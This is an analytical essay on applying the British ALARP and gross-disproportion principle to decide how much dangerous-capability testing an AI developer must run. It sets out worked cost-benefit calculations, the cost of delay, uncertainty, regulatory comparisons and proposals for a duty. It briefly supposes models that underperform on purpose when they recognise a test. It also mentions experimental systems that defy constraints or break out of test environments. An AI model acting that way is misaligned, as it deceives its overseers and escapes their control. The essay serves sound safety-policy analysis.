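- **s** is the chance that the next round reveals the capability if the model has it.
- **L** is the loss, in pounds, if the developer misses the capability and releases the model.
- **r** is the share of that loss that the developer would avert by finding the capability first.

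If C is the cost of the round and D is the disproportion factor, the developer may refuse the round only if:

**C > D × (p × s × L × r)**

The inputs in the following example are all invented. Suppose p is 2%, s is 30% and L is £5 billion, which is what HSE's current figure would put on preventing about 2,200 deaths. Let r be one half, because safeguards added after a discovery would sometimes fail. Each round costs £20 million. The benefit of the first round is:

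**0.02 × 0.3 × £5 billion × 0.5 = £15 million**

If the round finds nothing, the capability becomes less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

**new p = p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)**

Suppose there are 1,000 models like this one. Twenty have the capability, and the first round reveals it in six of them. That leaves 14 dangerous models among the 994 that passed, or 1.41%, down from 2%. A second round is therefore worth less than the first, and the benefit of each further round keeps falling as long as the rounds find nothing.

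| Round | Chance of the capability beforehand | Benefit of the round | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | £15.0 million | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.41% | £10.6 million | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.99% | £7.4 million | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.70% | £5.2 million | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.49% | £3.7 million | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.34% | £2.6 million | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.24% | £1.8 million | 11.1 |

With a factor of 1, the developer does not have to run any of these rounds. A factor of 3 requires three rounds and a factor of 10 requires six. Of the 20 dangerous models in every 1,000, three rounds would miss about seven and six rounds would miss about two.

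*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* uses a similar method, called value of information analysis, to decide how much to spend on checking software that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. For 100 images showing one serious type of fault, further checking was worth at most £5,107, which is the value of a perfect check. In the AI example, setting s to 100% gives the equivalent limit, which is £50 million before the multiplier.

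The table assumes that every round has the same 30% chance of success, regardless of what the developer tried in earlier rounds. Suppose instead that half of the 2% consists of cases that this method of elicitation can never detect, such as a model that underperforms on purpose whenever it recognises a test. In the other half, each round has a 60% chance of success. The first round is still worth £15 million, but the second is worth only £6.0 million and the third £2.4 million. A factor of 10 now requires three rounds, after which the model still has about a 1.1% chance of having the capability. The developer could then show that another round of the same kind was grossly disproportionate, even though the danger had fallen by less than half. It would need to repeat the calculation for a different method.

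Judging rounds one at a time can also give the wrong answer when a later round depends on an earlier one. Suppose the first £20 million round is mostly spent building tools and has only a 5% chance of revealing the capability, while a second round using those tools has a 50% chance. The first round alone costs eight times its benefit, so a developer using a disproportion factor of 3 could refuse it and never reach the second. Together, the two rounds cost £40 million and are worth about £26 million, a ratio of only 1.5. A regulator should require the developer to assess them as a single measure.

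### Why a much larger factor adds only a few rounds

Raising the factor from 3 to 10 more than triples what the developer must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit, yet it only doubles the number of rounds. The reason is that each negative result cuts the benefit of the next round by roughly the same proportion. If B is the benefit of the first round and p is small, the benefit after n negative rounds is about B × (1 − s)ⁿ. The developer must run another round as long as:

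**D × B × (1 − s)ⁿ ≥ C**

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

**n ≤ ln(D × B ÷ C) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − s))**

Multiplying D by k adds ln k to the top of the fraction, so the number of extra rounds is about:

**ln k ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − s))**

When s is 30%, doubling the factor adds about 1.9 rounds and multiplying it by ten adds about 6.5. Even a factor of 100, which no British regulator has suggested, would require only 13 rounds in the example. But whether the first few rounds are required can depend heavily on the factor. If Parliament replaced gross disproportion with a factor of 1, this developer would have to run no rounds instead of three or six.

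The result also depends on how good the tests are. If each round had only a 10% chance of revealing the capability, the first would be worth £5 million. A factor of 3 would then require no rounds, while a factor of 10 would require nine, three more than with the better tests. Weaker tests make the first round less valuable, but a round that finds nothing provides less reassurance, so the value of further rounds falls more slowly.

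Software companies face a similar decision when they test for bugs. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that the statisticians Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. The rule compares the cost of another day's testing with the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before. In the paper's example, a program has 1,250 simulated bugs, each taking an average of 50 days to find. If a day of testing costs five times as much as leaving a bug until after release, the team should stop after 82 days, with an estimated 261 bugs left.

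Here too, the amount of testing the rule calls for grows logarithmically with the cost of leaving a bug. If that cost rose fivefold, the rule would add about 80 days of testing, and a second fivefold rise would add only another 80.

The software team has one large advantage because it finds hundreds of bugs and can use the slowing rate of discovery to estimate how quickly testing finds the rest. Dalal and Mallows had at first assumed that the distribution of finding rates was known, which they called a "crucial assumption" in *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software* (1990). An AI developer whose rounds have all found nothing has no such data and would have to estimate s another way, for example by testing its methods on models with a deliberately hidden ability.

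### Whether delay counts as a sacrifice

Now suppose that each round also delays the model's release, which costs the developer £50 million. Each round then costs £70 million in total, 4.7 times the benefit of the first round. A factor of 3 no longer requires any testing, and a factor of 10 requires three rounds instead of six. The delay almost exactly cancels the effect of raising the factor from 3 to 10.

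*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) reaches the same result for software, that it is best to do no testing when testing or delay is very expensive. But in that model it is best not to use the system when faults after release would be very expensive compared with the system's usefulness. A regulator can't derive this second result from the gross disproportion inequality and would need a separate rule for refusing release.

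For the largest developers, £50 million is a small sum. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, which is about $184 million a day. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), an unnamed source put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, or about $109 million a day, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at the end of November at a rate of about $50 billion a year, which is about $137 million a day.

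A developer that delays a model loses only the revenue the model would have added, because customers keep paying for its older models. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, and a round of testing delays it by four weeks. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the lost revenue is about £400 million. If all of it counted as sacrifice, the round would cost about 28 times its benefit, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would not require the round.

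Revenue overstates the loss from delay, because ONR allows a company to count lost profit and the developer would save the cost of running the new model. The difference can be large. Anthropic, for example, returned to an operating loss in the third quarter despite higher revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Delay could still cost Anthropic money, since a company with an overall loss can profit from an additional product. But even if costs absorbed 60% of the new model's revenue, the round would cost about 12 times its benefit.

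The amount falls much further if the revenue is only postponed, because HSE then lets a company count little more than the interest on it. At 5% a year, four weeks' interest on £400 million is about £1.5 million. Adding that to the £20 million would not change the answers of three rounds and six.

But some of the revenue would probably be lost for good. A better model will soon replace this one, and if a rival releases it, the developer can't recover the lost weeks by selling its own for longer. Under the present British rules, a developer could probably count part of the lost profit as a cost of testing. The company that expected to earn most from a new model would then have the weakest duty to test it, even though that model might also have the most users and do the most harm. This would be hard to reconcile with ONR's refusal to consider whether a dutyholder can afford a measure.

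A regulator could reduce this problem while still counting the cost of delay. It could set a minimum testing period in advance, so that a developer could not count missing a release date within that period as a loss. It could also make developers plan their testing better. When a company rejects a measure largely because of lost production, HSE expects it to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the decision. An AI developer could similarly run several rounds at once, or run them while other teams prepare the model for release.

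In the example, running six rounds at the same time would cost £120 million for the tests but only £50 million for the delay. Each extra round in that batch would add £20 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would again have to run six rounds instead of three.

HSE also expects a company to count only the costs of the safety measure itself. If £8 million of the £20 million pays for a tool that the developer will later sell, the safety work costs only £12 million. If the first round caused no delay, it would then be compulsory even with a factor of 1.

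Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised not to let commercial pressure decide the matter. In a message after the company's stock-market debut in November, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe. Taken literally, this would give lost revenue no weight, which is stricter than ALARP. But the promise covers only Anthropic's own conduct, and a regulator would still have to decide which costs a developer with different priorities should be allowed to count.

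### A larger loss, and estimates that may be badly wrong

L deserves at least as much attention as the factor, since raising either tenfold has the same effect. The table gives the number of rounds the developer must run.

| Loss if the capability is missed | Cost of each round | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | £20 million | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| £5 billion | £70 million | 0 | 0 | 3 |
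| £50 billion | £20 million | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| £50 billion | £70 million | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A law could fix a strict factor and still have little effect if developers were free to choose a low L.

L also affects which dangers are worth this kind of search. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. At HSE's current figure, preventing 50 deaths is worth about £113 million, so the first round would be worth only about £340,000. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would not require the developer to spend £20 million on it. The test would justify that spending only if the disaster were much larger or much more likely.

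Nobody knows p or L nearly as precisely as the sum suggests. Suppose p could be anywhere between 0.2% and 20%, and L between £500 million and £50 billion. The benefit of the first round could then be anything from £150,000 to £1.5 billion. At £20 million a round, without delay, the number of rounds required is as follows.

| p at the start | L | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £500 million | 0 | 0 |
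| 2% | £5 billion | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | £50 billion | 15 | 20 |

Raising the factor from 2 to 10 adds at most five rounds in these cases, while moving from the lowest inputs to the highest adds 15 or 20. The factor matters most in the middle row, but a developer and a regulator with hundredfold uncertainty would have no good way to show that the middle row was right.

An uncertainty of this size is plausible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours that are too rare to appear in a small test but may appear once a model answers many more queries. They measured how likely individual queries were to draw dangerous chemical or biological information from several Claude models. They tried to use samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

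Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The errors were large in relative terms, but the average absolute error was below two percentage points. However, they had an easier task than a developer estimating p. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, knew which behaviour they were looking for, and could check their forecasts afterwards.

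Averaging over the uncertainty in p and L can also matter more than the disproportion factor. Suppose the three values of p in the table are equally likely, as are the three values of L, and that p and L are independent. The average benefit of the first round is then about £205 million, nearly 14 times the £15 million given by the middle values. Applying a factor of 10 to the middle-value benefit would require a developer to spend up to £150 million on the round, which is still less than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require using the average benefit.

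If the developer strictly followed HSE's advice to use cautious inputs, it would have to use the bottom row until it could rule out the high values. It would then have a reason to pay for research that narrowed the range, since 20 rounds would cost £400 million. A factor between 2 and 10 would still be useful if the regulator had set p and L for everyone, because companies would know how far their spending had to exceed the estimated benefit. If each developer sets its own p and L, the regulator should worry about those estimates before the factor.

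### Harm from the testing itself

Testing can also endanger people outside the company. Evaluators may remove a model's safety training, connect the model to tools and train it to do what they fear. Someone could steal that version, or it could break out of the test environment. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic faced scrutiny during 2026 after incidents in which experimental systems appeared to defy constraints. British law already covers people harmed by a search for danger, and Exolum was convicted for the way it looked for a leak.

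Let H be the expected harm to other people from running one round. One could add H to the cost of the round, but HSE lets a company count only its own costs. H is a loss of safety, so it belongs on the other side of the inequality, where it reduces the benefit. The developer may refuse the round if:

**C > D × (p × s × L × r − H)**

The choice matters because the factor multiplies everything inside the brackets. Suppose H is £5 million a round and there is no delay. If the developer adds H to the cost, a factor of 3 requires two rounds and a factor of 10 requires six. If it subtracts H from the benefit, the same factors require one and three. By the fifth round, testing is expected to cause more harm than it prevents, so if H is subtracted from the benefit, no factor can make that round compulsory.

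A developer should not be able to use careless testing as an excuse to test less. Suppose £2 million spent on better isolation would cut H from £5 million to £500,000. The isolation costs less than the harm it prevents, so the developer must pay for it even if the factor is 1. With the isolation in place, each round costs £22 million, and the developer must run two rounds if the factor is 3 and five if it is 10.

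### When the developer applies safeguards anyway

If the developer gives the model strong safeguards whatever the tests show, as several companies have done under precautionary ratings, a discovery can avert only the harm that would have got past those safeguards. If the discovery would change nothing that the developer does, r is zero and the round has no value. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* found that further checking was worth nothing for welds that had no fault, because better knowledge of the software's reliability was not expected to change how anyone inspected them.

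Suppose the safeguards would prevent 90% of the £5 billion loss, leaving £500 million. If finding the capability would lead the developer to take further steps that prevented half of the remainder, the first round would be worth:

**0.02 × 0.3 × £500 million × 0.5 = £1.5 million**

The round now costs about 13 times its benefit, so the developer does not have to pay for it even at a disproportion factor of 10. If the safeguards prevented only 80% of the loss, the first round would be worth £3 million, and the developer would have to pay for two rounds at that factor. The developer can therefore stop looking for the capability only if it has good evidence that its safeguards work.

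Spending the money on that evidence may protect people better. Suppose the 90% figure means that the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing completely and otherwise prevent all the harm. For £20 million, a team could attack them, with a 50% chance of finding such a failure in time for the developer to fix it. That work would be worth:

**0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × £5 billion = £5 million**

This is more than three times the value of another round of elicitation. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay for the attack on its safeguards but could refuse the elicitation.

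The calculation changes again for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. If the developer would respond to a discovery by withholding the model, it could avert nearly all the loss, and r would be close to 1. The first round would then be worth £30 million, and the developer would have to run two rounds with a factor of 1, five with a factor of 3 and eight with a factor of 10.

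## What the cases share, and what capability testing lacks

A developer could calculate the value of another round of elicitation, choose every input and show the result to nobody. Most of the British companies in the earlier cases also had to satisfy a court or an inspector. The table compares seven of those cases.

| Case | Who had to show what | Who checked | Good practice | Factor | What reopened the question |
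|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | The Coal Board: that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable | A court, after the death | Not decisive | "Gross", with no number | A fatal fall of rock |
| Factory noise (*Baker*) | The employers: that they had done all that was reasonably practicable | A court, decades later | An official noise code | None | Growing knowledge that quieter noise did harm |
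| Hinkley Point C design | EDF and AREVA: that they had missed no reasonable improvement | ONR, during the design assessment | Sizewell B and foreign reactors | No ratio published | ONR's doubts about pressure in the reactor building |
| Offshore platforms | The operator: that it had found and controlled every major hazard | HSE, through the safety case and inspections | A minimum standard | About 6, unconfirmed | Piper Alpha |
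| Onshore pipelines | The operator: that a refused measure cost too much | HSE | A minimum standard | 10 by default | A borderline ratio |
| Hunterston B | EDF: that the reactor would still shut down after a severe earthquake | ONR, before each restart | Little or none | None stated | More than 13 newly cracked bricks |
| Nimrod | The project team: that the aircraft was safe enough | QinetiQ, which did not read the reports | 30 years of flying, taken as proof | None | The loss of XV230 |

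### What settled each case

The disproportion factor decided very little in these cases. It matters most for pipelines, where operators can use past failures to estimate how often a pipe will leak. The published arguments over Hinkley Point C were mainly about engineering.

The burden of proof decided Edwards, because the widow did not have to show that the precaution was worth its cost. In the noise case, good practice decided the result, since the employers had followed the official code.

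At Hunterston B the inspector, ONR, mattered most. It could keep the reactors shut, so EDF had to answer its questions even when that took more than two years. The Nimrod safety case never got a comparable check.

A legislator could quickly copy the gross disproportion factor into an AI law. The rest of the system mattered more than the factor in these cases, and it would take much longer to build.

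### What is missing for AI

The first thing capability testing lacks is established good practice. In other industries, regulations and standards set general obligations, and engineers turn them into requirements for a particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that the most advanced AI has no equivalent yet. It compares the safety levels that each AI developer writes for itself with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers assign to equipment. The latter usually rest on an industry standard, such as the published international one that carmakers can follow.

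According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some developers treat a capability threshold as a signal to stop development or withhold the model, while others treat it as a trigger for particular safeguards. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets one limit for everyone. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flying hours.

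If a regulator took the leading companies' practice as its standard for AI, competition could loosen that standard, whereas Fingleton worried about a ratchet that only tightens. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* objects that the company did this because of competition from OpenAI.

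Capability testing also lacks accident frequencies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that there have been few incidents to count, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse the models and which targets are weak. Neither could estimate the value of another round of elicitation well without the other's knowledge. Records of near misses and small-scale harm would help, much as an oil company can learn something about large leaks from small ones.

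AI also lacks an inspector who must give permission. In the EU, a developer doesn't need a licence from the AI Office before releasing a model. Even a release licence might come too late, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. ONR would not let an operator run a reactor, even for its own use, before showing that it was safe.

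The last difference is who bears the risk. American nuclear regulators look at the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that AI may not need such a boundary, because companies sell their models worldwide and a cyber-attack can hit any connected system.

The choice of boundary could decide the calculation. About 1 person in 120 lives in Britain. If the harm in the worked case fell evenly across the world and the developer counted only the British share, the benefit of the first £20 million round would drop from £15 million to about £125,000. Even a disproportion factor of 100 would not require the developer to pay for that round. A national ALARP duty would therefore require almost no testing for a global danger unless it counted harm to people abroad.

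People in other countries would also have little say. People living near Sizewell could give evidence to a public inquiry, but someone in Lagos has no comparable way to challenge a testing decision made in San Francisco or London.

### Whether the 1974 Act already applies

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act covers every employer and makes no exception for software. A developer with staff in London is an employer, and testing and releasing models is part of its business. On a plain reading, the section could cover a release that exposes the public to a risk of injury. After the Luton Airport case, the developer could not simply answer that someone else caused the injury, though a court might treat a terrorist's deliberate act differently from a driver's.

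The section protects only health and safety. It would cover help with a biological weapon and might cover an attack on a hospital's computers, but it would not cover fraud or political manipulation. The Act extends to Great Britain, so a company that trains and tests in California and only sells from London could argue that it conducts the relevant part of its business elsewhere. It is also doubtful whether people injured abroad would count. A prosecutor would have to prove a real risk first.

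Section 6 of the same Act comes closer to requiring elicitation. Anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work must carry out the research needed to discover the risks it may create, and must eliminate or minimise those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. But the section was written for machinery and equipment, and a court might well decide that a model is neither.

HSE has said that it regulates uses of AI that affect health and safety at work, and that it expects employers to assess the risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. That would cover a warehouse with AI-controlled trucks, but it gives a developer no guidance on how hard to search a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. No prosecution of an AI developer appears to have tested whether section 3 applies, so the safest conclusion is that it might apply in a narrow set of cases and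 that nobody should depend on it.

### What the proposals for AI claim

Four publications have suggested or discussed ALARP for AI, and none of them proposes it as a rule for ending capability tests.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino make the fullest case in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written in 2023 about "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at school. The draft Act required developers to reduce these systems' risks "as far as possible". Their evidence against that wording comes from medical devices, where the same phrase already applied.

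In 2010 the European Commission objected to a device standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but to put that analysis in a separate document, so a rule that ignored cost led companies to hide their reasoning about it.

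This is a strong argument for letting a developer put cost in its file, where a regulator can challenge it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also think gross disproportion suits AI because many of its worst harms are unlikely but very grave, and the permitted disproportion can rise with the risk. They take seriously the objection that engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear, and that companies will tend to settle doubts in favour of lower costs. In response, they would weight the test towards caution and give regulators and affected people a part in setting it. The final Act did not adopt ALARP, and instead requires developers to reduce these risks as far as "technically feasible".

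*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a weaker claim. It says other industries use ALARP for risks between an upper and a lower limit, and that a different rule could be used there. It also notes complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. It recommends that companies set limits on risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Mature industries provide no obvious limit to copy, because the yearly chance regulators will accept of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion.

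*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* is the only one of the four with a worked calculation. Three of its five authors list HSE as an affiliation, though the paper isn't an official HSE statement. It treats a model's risk as ALARP once further checking would cost more than it is worth. That is a disproportion factor of 1, which sets the limit too low by British standards.

Its calculation works because the researchers tested their software on 246 X-ray images of welds whose condition was already known. Of the 64 cracked welds, the software passed two as sound. These counts let them estimate how often it would miss a crack and what a better estimate would be worth. A developer testing for a dangerous ability has no set of models known to have it, apart from those in which researchers have hidden such an ability.

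*Clear, Compelling Arguments* mentions ALARP only briefly. Its main argument concerns safety cases, and it challenges anyone who wants to base a release on elicitation. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the bird-strike test is only one step in showing that. The paper criticizes AI developers for tending to argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. On this view, even a perfect rule for when to stop testing would support only part of the case for release.

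### Unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, but the views are their own.

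Their main complaint is that the companies write as if a test result were the same as the model's ability. Google DeepMind, for example, described what it would do with models "reaching" a dangerous level, but it could only know which models it had assessed as being at that level. OpenAI's framework let the company investigate a worrying result and overrule it as a false alarm, but had no matching procedure for checking whether a reassuring result was wrong.

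Some of these documents have since changed. OpenAI now treats a round of elicitation as a lower bound, and the EU Code asks for a safety margin to allow for under-elicitation. But Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the chance that a test missed something, and a margin of 10 points on the test doesn't provide one. They accept that the estimate may be a guess. A company that put the chance of catastrophe from unforeseen causes at 5% would satisfy them on this point, since even a rough estimate is useful when a 20% chance calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

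They never discuss ALARP, but ALARP needs the same number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* casts more doubt on such calculations. It calls decision methods like cost-benefit analysis "largely untested" for the most advanced AI, and poorly suited to high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to price. It lists robust decision making as one alternative. Planners use this method for climate risks, trying each option against many possible futures and looking for one that does tolerably well in most. A developer could choose its testing budget this way, instead of optimizing it for a single guess that may be a hundred times too low.

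Collman and colleagues also want a company to estimate the total risk of its work and stop if that exceeds the benefits. Under ALARP, a company weighs only one further measure at a time, so ALARP for AI would also need an upper limit on risk, as it has on British nuclear sites.

### The loss with no known limit

Collman and colleagues observe that a bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, whereas nobody knows the worst that advanced AI could do. If the possible loss is infinite, testing would never end. The ratio of cost to benefit also could not show which tests to run, because a round with a 30% chance of finding the dangerous ability and a round with a 0.3% chance would both be worth an infinite amount. If testing itself carried any chance of causing the disaster, its net benefit would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

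One reply is that the loss is enormous but finite. At HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death, the loss of all 8.2 billion people alive comes to:

**8.2 billion × £2,264,000 = about £18.6 quadrillion**

The worked case assumes that each round costs £20 million and that there is initially a 2% chance that the model has the ability. Replacing the £5 billion loss with this one gives a definite answer. A disproportion factor of 1 requires 42 rounds, and a factor of 10 requires 49. The 49 rounds would cost £980 million, which the largest developers could pay.

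HSE's figure is meant for small changes in ordinary risks, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 to allow for them would add only 19 rounds. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the 49th round is as likely to succeed as the first. Long before then, the developer should have changed its method or stopped relying on tests. The ratio is still meaningful when the loss is very large, but the answer then depends on how well the tests work after they have already failed many times.

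The other reply is to leave cases involving extinction out of the ratio. A developer that cannot show that the chance of extinction is below some very low limit would not be allowed to release the model, whatever the next test costs. This is more honest than pretending to know a precise value for humanity. The developer would still need to know when its evidence was good enough to show that it had met the limit, and ALARP provides no way to decide that.

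### The least that a duty would need

A workable duty could begin by requiring the developer to finish a written argument for stopping testing before it starts using the model internally. The developer would state which ability it looked for, whose resources it tried to match, which tests it ran, and how likely it thinks it is that the tests missed something. It would also give evidence that the tests can find that ability when it is present. A named person would sign the argument and so accept the remaining risk.

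Developers benefit from low risk estimates, so they should not be the only ones making them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests dividing a threat into steps and having different assessors estimate each one. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. No single assessor could then easily bias the overall estimate.

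The developer would list the further tests it had considered and rejected, with the cost of each, what it might have found and why it was rejected, as ONR's dutyholders already do for safety measures. A regulator could then see whether the developer had split one useful programme into several parts that each looked useless, or had based a test's cost on the most expensive way of doing it. An inspector who had seen other companies' lists would also quickly notice any tests the developer hadn't thought of.

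The developer would also have to state in advance what would trigger new testing. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* recommends that a company review its safety case after retraining, after a change in how people use the model, or when monitoring turns up something that undermines an assumption. Elicitation needs triggers of its own, such as the discovery of the same ability in a similar model, a new method that raises scores by more than a stated amount, or a large fall in the price of computing. The triggers should be numerical where possible, like EDF's limit of 13 cracked bricks.

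Incidents belong on the list as well. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies, after an accident or a near miss, look for risks they had not formally recorded and add them to those they manage. An AI developer could do the same whenever a user gets something from a model that the developer's tests had indicated it could not produce.

This paperwork would not help if nobody read it, as the Nimrod project showed. Someone outside the company would have to examine the argument, repeat some of the tests and have the power to hold back the model. The regulator would also have to set the same disproportion factor and value of the loss for everyone.
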